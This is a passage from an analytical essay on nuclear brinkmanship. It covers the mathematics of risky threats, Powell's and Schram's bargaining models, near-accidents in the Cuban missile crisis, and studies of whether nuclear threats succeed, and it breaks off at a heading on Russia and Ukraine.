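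If states behaved the same way, a threatener relying on a small chance of something terrible would need a higher π than the formula gives. But the players had to discover which planet was dangerous, which is harder when attacks are rare, whereas a government that has received an explicit threat already knows what would bring the punishment. The experiment may be more relevant to P. Even after the researchers explained where the pirates came from, 71 players still did little to avoid the dangerous planet. Some targets apparently keep doing what gets them punished, although losing points in a game is poor evidence of how many governments would.

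### Repeating the threat

A risk that is tolerable once may not be tolerable as a policy. If each occasion carries an independent risk r of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n occasions is

```
1 − (1 − r)^n
```

If a threatener carries out Schelling's one-in-twenty threat of war fourteen times, the chance of war is slightly more than half. Schelling also compared a 1 per cent weekly risk of disaster to steady damage. Over a year, the damage would add up to 52 per cent of a disaster, spread across the weeks, whereas the risk comes to about a 41 per cent chance of a whole disaster, which could strike in a single day. For the threatener in the worked example, who has 1 to gain and 99 to lose, one week at that risk cancels the value of compliance.

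The same threatener does better with a threat that creates a risk only if it fails. Each threat has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of leading to disaster, so the combined risk is half of 1 per cent. If he makes 100 such threats, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent if he had threatened certain punishment each time. But a single disaster wipes out the gains from 99 successes. He has a 61 per cent chance of getting through all 100 threats without a disaster, in which case he will have about 95 successes and no evidence that the policy was dangerous.

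Some writers have concluded that nuclear war must come eventually. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a mathematical certainty within a decade. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues more carefully, comparing nuclear deterrence to air travel, where good management makes a crash unlikely on any particular flight but airlines still cannot expect to avoid crashes forever. He thinks this holds even though people partly control the risk, since they also partly control the murder rate, and a city with ten murders a year can still expect one in the next decade. Stärk (2025), in *False Twins*, adds that the longer states keep nuclear weapons, the greater the chance of nuclear war at some point, even if it never becomes more likely at any particular moment.

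The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to this reasoning in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The formula above treats each occasion like a separate toss of a coin, but people react to what has already happened. Nye thought that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been so likely in 1962. The risk can also shrink over time. He quoted a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and each later year's risk is 80 per cent of the one before, the total for all time is only about 5 per cent, because

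```
0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ...) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05
```

Nye is right that disaster is not a mathematical certainty, but his argument doesn't show that the risk will fall, and experience can also raise it. Rendall notes that NASA officials grew more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until the *Challenger* disaster. Governments may likewise become careless after a long quiet period, though a near miss may make them more careful. The figure of 39 per cent for 100 threats therefore illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but doesn't predict the outcome of a real series of crises.

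### People who are not party to the dispute

The threatener's formula includes his own loss, Y, and takes account of the target's loss, X, because it affects what the target will do. It leaves out everyone else. Let Z be the harm that the disaster would do to bystanders, measured on the same scale as the threatener's loss, which is itself a generous assumption. A threatener who counted this harm as his own would need

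```
π < (1 − P) / ( P(Y + Z) )
```

With the same numbers as before, no threat meets both this condition and the lower limit if Z exceeds about 91. The threatener would lose 99. So if bystanders together would lose as much as he would, a threat that looks profitable to him does more harm than good on average.

In a nuclear war Z could be far larger than that. Rendall's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2021) argues that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties. Smoke from burning cities could cool the climate, an effect known as nuclear winter, and ruin harvests in countries uninvolved in the conflict. Vega (2023) complains that the United States government has persistently left out nuclear winter and the resulting famine from its nuclear policies.

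The bystanders put at risk include future generations. Rendall describes nuclear deterrence as "front-loaded" because the generation that relies on it gets the benefits immediately, including what many people believe is a lower risk of conventional war, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. If the yearly risk is low, each generation may judge it worth taking until deterrence fails. He likens the Cold War to Athens and Sparta risking the destruction of much of the planet to deter each other. Like people in neutral countries today, future people have no say and may benefit little.

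This objection holds even if no disaster happens. *Deterrence and deontology* (McMahan, 1985) sets out the test of proportionality. An act passes only if the good it is meant to achieve outweighs the bad consequences it might cause, taking into account how likely each is. A threat that ends peacefully may still have failed this test when the threatener made it, because it exposed bystanders to too large a risk for what he hoped to gain.

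A defender of deterrence can apply the same test and reach the opposite answer. Kavka's *Some paradoxes of deterrence* describes a "Special Deterrent Situation", in which a deterrer can probably prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and weighing the harms by their probabilities substantially favours having it. Yet if the attack came anyway, the deterrer would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

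A fractional threat lowers the expected harm, so it is easier to justify by weighing harms against benefits. But Kavka's difficulty remains, because the deterrer still intends to harm innocent people if the outcome of the lottery is retaliation. A machine that retaliates automatically would spare him the later decision, but he would be responsible for switching it on.

Nye's defence is less paradoxical. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) he argues that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to find the best way to lower it. Weapons nobody could use would not deter, and weapons that were too easy to use might cause the war they were meant to prevent, so he too looks for a level of risk between two limits. In *The Strategist* he adds that the present generation owes future ones a roughly equal chance of survival, which does not require removing every risk. He also warns that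 giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally could embolden aggressors. He considers a cumulative risk of 5 per cent compatible with living morally.

That is a better defence of keeping nuclear weapons than of brinkmanship. Garwin's total stays at 5 per cent only because the risk falls every year, whereas a government that practises brinkmanship raises it on purpose. To justify this, the government has to show that the extra risk prevents something worse, for bystanders as well as for itself. In the worked example, suppose that compliance would spare the bystanders a conventional war that would do them 1 unit of harm. The threat succeeds 95 per cent of the time and ends in disaster 0.5 per cent of the time, so on average it benefits them unless the disaster would do them more than 190 units of harm. People living next to the threatened ally might accept those terms, but people on another continent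 would have no reason to, because the conventional war would not have touched them and they could starve after a nuclear one.

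## Who gives way when both sides can raise the risk?

In the previous section, the threatener alone set the odds, then waited for the other side to respond. In many nuclear confrontations, both sides can add to the danger and either can end it by giving way. Each must then decide how much risk to accept in the hope that the other will give way first.

The political scientist Robert Powell developed the standard mathematical theory of such contests. His *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) modelled a crisis as bargaining between two states that are unsure of each other's determination. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, states compete by taking steps that might end in disaster, until one finds the risk too high and withdraws. His 2003 article used a simpler model, in which the risk rises for as long as the crisis lasts and each state decides only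 how long to hold on.

### How much risk is winning worth?

The crisis can end in three ways for a state. It prevails and gains w, it submits and loses s, or events get out of control and it loses d. Suppose the state could be sure of prevailing if it ran a risk r of disaster. It would do so if the gamble were at least as good as submitting:

```
(1 − r) × w  −  r × d  ≥  −s,    which means    r ≤ (w + s) / (w + d)
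```

Powell calls the right-hand side the state's resolve, R. It is the largest risk of disaster the state would run to prevail. If winning is worth 10, submitting is worth −5 and disaster is worth −140, then R is 15/150, or 10 per cent. At that risk, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 140 = −5, the same as submitting.

If submitting would mean a loss of 20 instead of 5, resolve rises from 10 to 20 per cent. If the loss from submitting stays at 5 but the loss from disaster rises to 1,490, resolve falls to 1 per cent. Two states with identical arsenals can therefore have very different resolve if one cares much more about the issue. This is Powell's answer to the worry that two invulnerable arsenals would cancel each other out.

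### An auction in which both sides pay

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the states bid risk instead of money. Suppose one state would hold on until the accumulated risk reached 4 per cent, and the other only until it reached 2 per cent. Unless disaster comes first, the crisis ends at 2 per cent, when the second state gives way. The higher bidder wins, as in an ordinary auction, but the loser has run the same 2 per cent risk and gets nothing for it. Economists call this a second-price all-pay auction, because the second-highest bid sets the price and losers pay too.

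If both states know which of them is more resolute, even without knowing each other's exact resolve, the less resolute one expects the other to accept more risk than it would. It therefore does best to give way before there is any risk. Powell concludes that a small nuclear state can probably deter the United States from overthrowing its government, since the government would usually run greater risks to survive than the United States would to remove it.

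A crisis therefore requires enough uncertainty that each state thinks it has a fair chance of being the more resolute one. In Powell's model, the risk is greatest when the balance of resolve is hardest to judge. If a state's opponent comes to seem tougher, the risk at first rises, because the state is no longer so clearly ahead, then falls once the opponent seems clearly ahead. In a 1988 article, Powell also found that crises are less likely over severe conflicts of interest than over milder ones.

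In *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, another chapter of the 1990 book, Powell removed the limit on how many steps the states could take. As the crisis continues, each state becomes more confident that the other is resolute, because an irresolute state would probably have given way by then. If both are irresolute, they misjudge each other more with every step.

### Why states stop far short of their limit

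In Powell's example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. By the formulas in his appendix, it would hold on until the risk reached about 2.5 per cent, but half the time the other state gives way sooner.

The state stops so early because its resolve is the risk it would accept for certain victory, and holding on longer only makes victory somewhat more likely. With the payoffs above, disaster would leave the state 135 worse off than submitting, while victory would leave it 15 better off. An extra 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth accepting only if it brings at least a 0.9 per cent chance that the other state will give way. Early in the crisis the chance is that high, because many opponents would drop out quickly. Those that remain later are mostly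 tougher, and once the risk reaches about 2.5 per cent, adding more is no longer worthwhile.

In Powell's model, states are very reluctant to raise the risk and do so only when they are even more reluctant to back down. He makes this point in reply to some scholars who had taken brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to run risks, and who treated leaders' caution in real crises as evidence against the theory.

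The more resolute state sometimes gives way first, because each side's bid also depends on what the other believes. Suppose that A's real resolve is 5 per cent, but B thinks there is an even chance that it exceeds 10 per cent. B's real resolve is 12 per cent, but A thinks there is an even chance that it is below 3 per cent. By Powell's formulas, A would hold on until the risk reached about 3.0 per cent, but B gives way at about 1.8 per cent. B stops first because it expects a long contest against a tough opponent, while A expects B to give way soon.

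A state can also change its own resolve by making disaster less terrible. Powell's article was partly about the missile defence system that President George W. Bush ordered in December 2002. If a defence reduces the expected damage from an attack by a fraction e, the state behaves as if its resolve were

```
(w + s) / ( w + (1 − e) × d )
```

With the same payoffs, a defence that halves the damage raises effective resolve from 10 to about 19 per cent, and one that prevents nine-tenths of the damage raises it to about 63 per cent. The defended state is more likely to get its way, but it also pushes harder. If it had been clearly less resolute than its opponent, a moderately good defence makes it harder to judge which side is more resolute. Powell finds that in a confrontation with a highly resolute opponent, the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States rises as the defence improves,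 and falls only once the defence is very good. This happens even if nobody overestimates how well the defence works.

The percentages are only illustrations, because Powell chose a convenient mathematical form for each state's beliefs and nobody can measure w, s and d for a real government. The exact figures don't affect the general conclusion that a state stops well short of its resolve when holding on doesn't guarantee victory.

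### Does it help to make the danger rise faster?

Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, showed that under certain conditions making the danger rise faster does not help a side win, just as Schelling's climber would gain no advantage by choosing a steeper part of the slope. Both sides give way sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. A state prepared to accept a total risk of 2.5 per cent will hold on for 25 days if each day adds 0.1 percentage points, and for five days if each day adds 0.5.

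The result holds because the states care about the risk and not about time. Powell's version of the model makes plain that the result requires states to be able to decide only when to stop, not how quickly the danger grows, and that what they would gain or lose from each outcome must stay the same throughout the crisis.

Real crises often violate these conditions. Keeping an army mobilised is expensive, so a slow crisis may cost more than a fast one that carries the same risk of disaster. Risk may also rise in large steps, and a state willing to accept a total risk of 2.5 per cent cannot take half of a step that adds 5 per cent. Powell points out that a state expecting to win at the current level of fighting would want to slow the growth of the risk, but his model does not let it do so. He thought that letting states control the pace might explain why some Cold War strategists valued being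 stronger at each level of escalation, but would complicate the mathematics enormously.

### When a stronger force brings more risk

In the auction model, armies matter only because fighting creates risk, and they do not help either side win. Commanders often have to weigh power against risk, because a larger force is more likely to win but may also be more likely to set off a nuclear war. Powell (2015) added this trade-off in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*.

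In the new model, a challenger first decides how much force to use, which determines its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender then decides how likely that war is to turn nuclear. In the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), Peter Schram compares this choice to changing the alert level of the defender's forces. The model assumes that using more force always allows more risk, and that the defender can raise the risk publicly and believably without changing who would win the conventional war.

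The Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012) summarises a lecture Powell gave on an early version. In that account, if both sides know the challenger is more resolute, the challenger adds force until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. If both know the defender is more resolute, the challenger keeps its force small enough that the crisis stays fairly stable and the defender cannot raise the risk beyond what the challenger will accept. When neither side knows who is more resolute, the challenger may use a great deal of force and both may run a high risk.

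A simplified example shows how the trade-off restrains a challenger. Take the payoffs used earlier and suppose that the defender fights back but adds no risk of its own. Suppose also that the risk of nuclear war is proportional to the square of the challenger's chance of winning, so a force with half the chance carries a quarter of the risk. The challenger does best as follows:

| Risk carried by a force certain to win | Chance of winning that the challenger chooses | Risk it runs |
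|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 51% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 1.4% |

As force becomes more dangerous, the challenger uses much less of it, and the total risk falls. But the challenger still attacks, even in the last row.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out a related idea in 1965, the stability-instability paradox, in which stability at the nuclear level may encourage fighting below it. If both sides have secure nuclear forces, neither can sensibly start a nuclear war, so both may feel safer starting a conventional one. In Powell's version, a less stable nuclear balance, in which force brings more risk, makes very violent conflicts less likely but limited ones more likely.

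In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) tested the paradox with a new dataset on states' nuclear capabilities. They found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. This supports Snyder's version, but so few countries have nuclear weapons that a statistical pattern among them may have other causes. Testing Powell's version would require comparing conflicts at different levels of violence.

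Recent wars have revived interest in the stability-instability paradox. *Has the Forgotten “Stability-Instability Paradox” Belatedly Reared Its Ugly Head in Ukraine?* (2023) argues that Russia's nuclear threats helped it wage a conventional war, because Western governments ruled out direct intervention in advance and withheld some weapons. *Nuclear Opportunism* extends the paradox to wars in which one side has no nuclear weapons but has a nuclear-armed patron, arguing that the nuclear balance between the patrons keeps such a war from spreading but allows it to be long and brutal. Neither case shows how much of this restraint came from fear of nuclear war, because Western governments also had other reasons to avoid fighting Russia.

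Critics of the paradox reply that nobody can be sure a conventional war will stay conventional, as Schelling argued about limited war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that each side of this debate is right under some conditions. A state can coerce a nuclear rival with conventional force if it has strong nuclear forces of its own and a plan to win within limits on the war's location, duration, forces and targets. Such limits also make winning harder, so the article predicts that these opportunities will be rare.

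### When nuclear risk calls for a larger army

Powell assumes that more force means more danger. In Schram's model, described earlier, a larger army can also reduce the danger by making a war shorter. The defender's army is large enough to deter a challenge only if it meets two conditions:

```
Defender is willing to fight:       p ≥ 1 − α × vD / (cD + n × ND)
Challenger is unwilling to fight:   p ≥ α × vC / (cC + n × NC)
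```

Here p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, which the defender raises by arming. For the defender (D) and the challenger (C), v is the value of the disputed territory, c is the cost of fighting per unit of time, and N is the loss from a nuclear exchange. As before, n is the rate at which a war might turn nuclear, and α sets how quickly a war ends conventionally.

A higher n makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. Suppose that α is 0.25 and that each side has a c of 1 and an N of 100. The defender then needs at least this chance of winning to deter a challenge:

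| Value of the territory to each side | No nuclear risk (n = 0) | n = 0.005 | n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 3.2 | 80% | 53% | 60% |

In the first row, neither side cares much about the territory, and deterrence is difficult because the defender is reluctant to fight. Nuclear risk makes the defender more reluctant, so it has to be surer of winning before it will fight. In the second row, both sides care more, and deterrence is difficult at first because the challenger is eager to fight. Some nuclear risk then lets the defender deter with a smaller army, but doubling that risk makes the defender the reluctant side, and the army it needs grows again. The changes are large even though no war in the table would have more than about a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear.

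Schram uses this to explain why nuclear risk might have helped protect West Germany but been less useful in places that mattered less to both superpowers. He suggests that tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam could have been counterproductive, because the United States might have needed even more conventional forces there before accepting the added danger. In his model, nuclear risk always makes war less likely, but sometimes only because the defender gives way without a fight.

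In Powell's model, states always use less force when they face greater nuclear danger, but in Schram's they may use more, to end a war quickly. Schram suggests that this may help explain why India sent more than 40,000 additional soldiers and police to Jammu and Kashmir in 2019, when it abolished the region's special status and risked a confrontation with Pakistan. This explanation is speculative, because he had no access to the Indian leaders' deliberations and they would have had reason to send troops simply to control unrest.

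In Schram's model, neither side can quit a war once it has started, so the only chance to give way is before the fighting, and there is no contest of nerves like Powell's. Only the defender can choose how heavily to arm, and Schram acknowledges that some of his results might not hold if the challenger could do so too. He also objects to an assumption in Powell's 2015 model, because a defender has every reason to announce falsely that it has made its forces dangerously likely to launch. Outsiders may be unable to check such a claim, whereas they can see an army more easily.

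The two models also differ on whether a resolute defender can prove its resolve without a war. In Powell's 2015 model, raising the nuclear risk does not hurt the defender unless fighting breaks out, so an irresolute defender can do the same, and a resolute one must sometimes go to war to distinguish itself. In a version of Schram's model where the challenger doesn't know how much the defender cares, a resolute defender can deter the challenger by building a larger army than an irresolute one would pay for, since an army costs money even in peacetime.

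## Did uncontrolled risk decide real nuclear crises?

In the models of the previous section, the danger is real, both governments can see it, and fear of it makes one of them give way. Historians have to establish each of these separately. A crisis may have come closer to disaster than leaders knew, and a danger they don't know about puts no pressure on them. Leaders may also fear losing control and still settle for other reasons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most closely studied nuclear crisis and the standard example of Schelling's theory.

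### What nearly went wrong in October 1962

The Soviet Union had been secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy revealed this on television on 22 October and announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". More than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

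Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, describes several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis that might have led to war, many of which the political scientist Scott Sagan had found in archives. On 25 October, a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, signalling that nuclear war had begun. Pilots started their engines and headed down the runway until an officer drove onto it to stop them.

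An American U-2 spy plane then strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters set out to intercept it. The American fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles, because that was standard procedure during an alert. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, where aircraft lit it up with flares and fired tracer bullets. One of its commanders thought he was under attack, so he ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had stayed on the bridge long enough to read an apologetic signal from one of the American ships, and the submarine did not fire. The next day, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. It was a false alarm, caused when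 someone loaded a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Soviet forces in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for the battlefield, and for several days the local commander rather than Moscow controlled them. American intelligence had missed these weapons and believed there were 10,000 Soviet troops on the island when there were 40,000. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, learned this at a conference in Havana in 1992. He then put the probability that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 per cent. This was a guess made in shock, and it applies only to an invasion, which Kennedy never ordered.

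These incidents are good evidence that events could have escaped the two leaders' control. They are much weaker evidence of how likely that was, because each time someone on the spot noticed the mistake or held back, and it is hard to know how often someone would have done so.

### What the leaders knew

The torpedo and the tactical weapons made the crisis more dangerous, but they could not have made Kennedy give way because he did not know about them. The danger may have frightened Soviet leaders. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how much of the evidence emerged only after the late 1980s, when former officials from both sides began to meet at conferences and the first Soviet documents appeared.

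Other incidents were visible at the time. Pauly and McDermott say the two U-2 flights and the false missile warnings made the situation seem to be slipping out of control. The psychologist James Blight studied how this felt to those involved, using Kennedy's secret recordings of his advisers' meetings, other documents and interviews. Katzenstein reports that Blight concluded Kennedy, McNamara and others felt drawn against their will into a conflict they might not be able to stop.

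Khrushchev expressed a similar fear in a letter to Kennedy on 26 October, comparing the crisis to a knot that would become impossible to untie if both men kept pulling on the rope. The letter is weaker evidence than the recordings, because someone who wants his opponent to relent has reason to warn of uncontrollable danger whether or not he believes in it.

Schelling, who had explained how leaders might exploit a loss of control, saw less danger of it during the crisis than the leaders did. According to Katzenstein, he was exuberant at the prospect of Khrushchev's humiliation and could not understand the anxiety around Kennedy. Soon afterward, he told the film director Stanley Kubrick that he could think of no plausible path to nuclear war.

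### Who gave way?

Americans at first remembered the Cuban missile crisis as a contest of nerve that Khrushchev lost. In that version, Kennedy's blockade created a shared risk that Khrushchev was less willing to bear, which fits Schelling's theory well.

The secret part of the settlement makes this harder to believe. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) uses the recordings to show how Kennedy came to accept it. On 27 October he told his advisers that any rational man would consider it fair to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, objected that America's allies would lose faith in its protection. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to offer the trade to the Soviet ambassador anyway. He hid it even from his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, who later conducted foreign policy without knowing about it. Bundy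 eventually admitted that he and the others who knew had misled their colleagues and successors into believing that standing firm had been enough.

In Powell's models one side wins and the other loses, whereas in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 each side gave something up. The fear of losing control therefore seems to have pushed both leaders towards a bargain, but it is much less clear that this fear determined who got the better terms. Khrushchev also had other reasons to withdraw the missiles, including the American forces ready to invade Cuba and Kennedy's promise not to invade if the missiles were removed.

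American nuclear superiority may have been another reason Khrushchev yielded. The United States had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Preble and Ruiz argue that this meant nothing to Kennedy, who said afterwards that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) that the strategic balance mattered, but he thought this revealed little about basic policy questions and that historical work on the crisis was still in its infancy. Both views of the balance could be right, because it could have frightened Khrushchev without reassuring Kennedy. The more Khrushchev was yielding to a stronger arsenal or army, the less the risk of an accident explains his decision.

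### Someone still has to choose

None of these accidents could have started a nuclear war unless somebody chose to order a launch. Powell objected to threats that rely on chance for this reason.

Trachtenberg later attacked the idea of inadvertent war on historical grounds in an essay published in the winter of 1990–91. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) recall the essay in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name. Trachtenberg argued that the idea rested to an extraordinary degree on a single episode, the crisis of July 1914, when military plans had supposedly swept Europe's statesmen into the First World War. He found little evidence for this. In his view, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to control events rather than losing control of them. Trachtenberg also warned that talk of impersonal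 forces helps politicians escape responsibility for their choices.

Other scholars dispute his reading of 1914. Even if he was right, leaders then had weeks to negotiate, while a leader who receives a missile warning may have only minutes. His argument is stronger against the idea that crises escalate on their own than against the possibility that a leader will make a terrible decision in a hurry.

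Pauly and McDermott, as explained earlier, place the element of chance in people's reactions. Each of the three sources of chance that they distinguish has a parallel in October 1962:

| Source of chance | Who still has a choice | Example from 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | The leader, who must decide how to respond | A U-2 strays over Siberia |
| Loss of self-control | The leader, who may act out of anger, panic or a false belief | Khrushchev, short of sleep, flies into a rage and issues contradictory orders |
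| Loss of control over others | A subordinate, or the enemy | A submarine commander orders a nuclear torpedo readied |

Their case rests on psychological research. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. They also tend to see an adversary as more unified than it is, so they may mistake one officer's unauthorised shot for a government's decision.

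Governments have sometimes tried to make an opponent fear their anger. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Washington warned Moscow not to send troops, and the Soviet ambassador replied that his leaders had become so angry that they wanted to send them. Pauly and McDermott distinguish real emotion from pretence, such as Richard Nixon's attempt in 1969 to seem out of control.

The Cuban crisis only partly supports Pauly and McDermott. Kennedy was furious when he first learned of the missiles, but by the most dangerous days he was looking for a way out. If fear usually replaces anger as danger grows, emotion makes leaders most cautious just when brinkmanship requires them to seem dangerous. The political scientist Joshua Rovner raised a broader doubt in the roundtable that Hymans and colleagues published, suggesting that threats of this kind may not matter much, neither giving leverage nor causing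 escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect of such threats was still unclear.

Studies of accidents and command systems suggest that uncontrolled risk may come from the organisations that handle nuclear weapons rather than from the leader's temperament. Sagan compared two theories of dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, well-run organisations can control it. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Katzenstein reports that Sagan found strong evidence for both but settled on the second, because organisations actively resisted learning from their own mistakes. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, his 1993 study of command systems, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair argued that both superpowers had prepared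 to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, which left very little time to find out whether the warning was real.

A calm and sensible president could order a launch under those conditions if his information was wrong. He would be making a choice, as Pauly and McDermott insist, but his preference for peace would not prevent the launch. Their framework allows for false alarms and for officers with delegated authority, so the disagreement is mostly about which source of chance is larger. That question matters for coercion because a government can observe the other side's alert level more easily than its leader's state of mind, so a threat that depends on procedures is easier for the target to assess.

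### False alarms and the yearly risk

Some of the most alarming incidents happened outside any crisis over a particular demand. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five missile launches from the United States, one after another, all at its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had instructions to report any apparent attack, but he treated this one as a false alarm, noting that radar operators could not confirm it and that five missiles were very few for a first strike. He later called his decision a "50–50" guess at best. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. In January 1995, another false alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who received the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

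Accidents with nuclear weapons are a separate danger. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its nuclear bombs failed. In 1968 another bomber crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in its four bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion in either place would have led to war only if someone had mistaken it for an attack.

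Such stories are very hard to turn into a yearly probability. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of about 0.35 per cent a year for a large-scale nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 200 years would be about 50 per cent. The estimate is Bayesian, so it expresses a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. It also includes deliberate wars, so the risk of inadvertent war would be only part of it.

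The historical record can rule out only fairly high estimates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war followed in the next 77 years. If the yearly risk had been constant, the chance of so long a peace would have been:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.35% | 76% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |

An analyst could instead estimate the yearly risk of inadvertent war by multiplying the yearly rate of serious false alarms by the chance that one of them leads to war. If such an alarm happens once in 20 years and one in 1,000 would lead to war, the yearly risk is 0.005 per cent. If one in 20 would, the risk is 0.25 per cent, or 50 times higher. The history of false alarms cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, because none has yet led to war. Neither method shows how far a government raises the risk when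 it practises brinkmanship.

### Do nuclear threats get results?

If uncontrolled risk gives nuclear powers leverage, it should affect how often they get their way. Two articles in the same 2013 journal issue reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) found in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that compellent threats were no more likely to succeed when nuclear states made them. They extended the argument in a later book, whose chapter *Standoffs* describes their data on 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. The data exclude demands by states already at war with each other.

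*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, reports that nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. But the nuclear states' 20 per cent was ten successes in about 50 attempts, so six more would have matched the other states' rate. The figures are better evidence that nuclear weapons bring no large advantage than that they are a handicap.

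Kroenig (2013) used the International Crisis Behavior database and found that states with a nuclear advantage over their opponents were more likely to win crises. This held among all states and among nuclear-armed states alone. Building on brinkmanship theory, he argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. In Powell's formula for resolve, superiority reduces d, the loss from disaster.

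The two studies measure different things:

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Explicit demands backed by a threat of force | International crises, with or without a threat |
| Nuclear measure | Whether the threatener has nuclear weapons, and whether it has an advantage | Which side has the nuclear advantage |
| Success | The target gives in to the threat | The state wins the crisis |
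| Finding | No advantage for nuclear states | Superior states win more often |

Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the Soviet Union had only denounced the operation. *Standoffs* also points out that studies using such data tend to count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, even though Iraq had rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight.

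Kroenig replies that their data produce bizarre results. In 10 of their 29 statistical models, having nuclear weapons made a threatener significantly less likely to succeed, and some models showed the same for conventional strength. He concludes that something must be wrong with the data. Bad data can produce surprising results, but so can the way states choose when to make threats. A weak state that would suffer badly from a failed threat may make one only when it expects to win.

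Strong states may also ask for more. Suppose a strong state always demands 60 per cent of a disputed territory and a weak one 20 per cent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are identical, yet the strong state gains three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result survives a correction for possible selection effects, but such corrections depend on knowing how states choose their disputes.

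Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that neglecting such choices has misled both camps. A state that sees a crisis coming and fears its opponent's arsenal can avoid the crisis by conceding early. The states that remain in a crisis are well matched, so their arsenals no longer predict who will win. The nuclear balance should clearly affect the outcome only when a threat takes the target by surprise. In an earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent above, which covers all military threats by nuclear-armed states, not just nuclear ones.

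Even the Cuban crisis is hard to classify. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley used the crisis to ask whether some of their findings depend on arbitrary decisions about which state was the challenger.

Neither study directly measures uncontrolled risk. If Kroenig is right, larger arsenals help states win, but they might do so without anyone fearing an accident. Sechser and Fuhrmann come closer when they examine whether nuclear states escalate crises more than other states do. They find that nuclear states do not manipulate risk as brinkmanship theorists expect, and that leaders often pass up chances to exploit their arsenals even when the alternative is political defeat. They explain that leaders prefer to keep control. If so, real brinkmanship is too rare to judge from overall success rates whether it works.

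### Russia's threats over Ukraine

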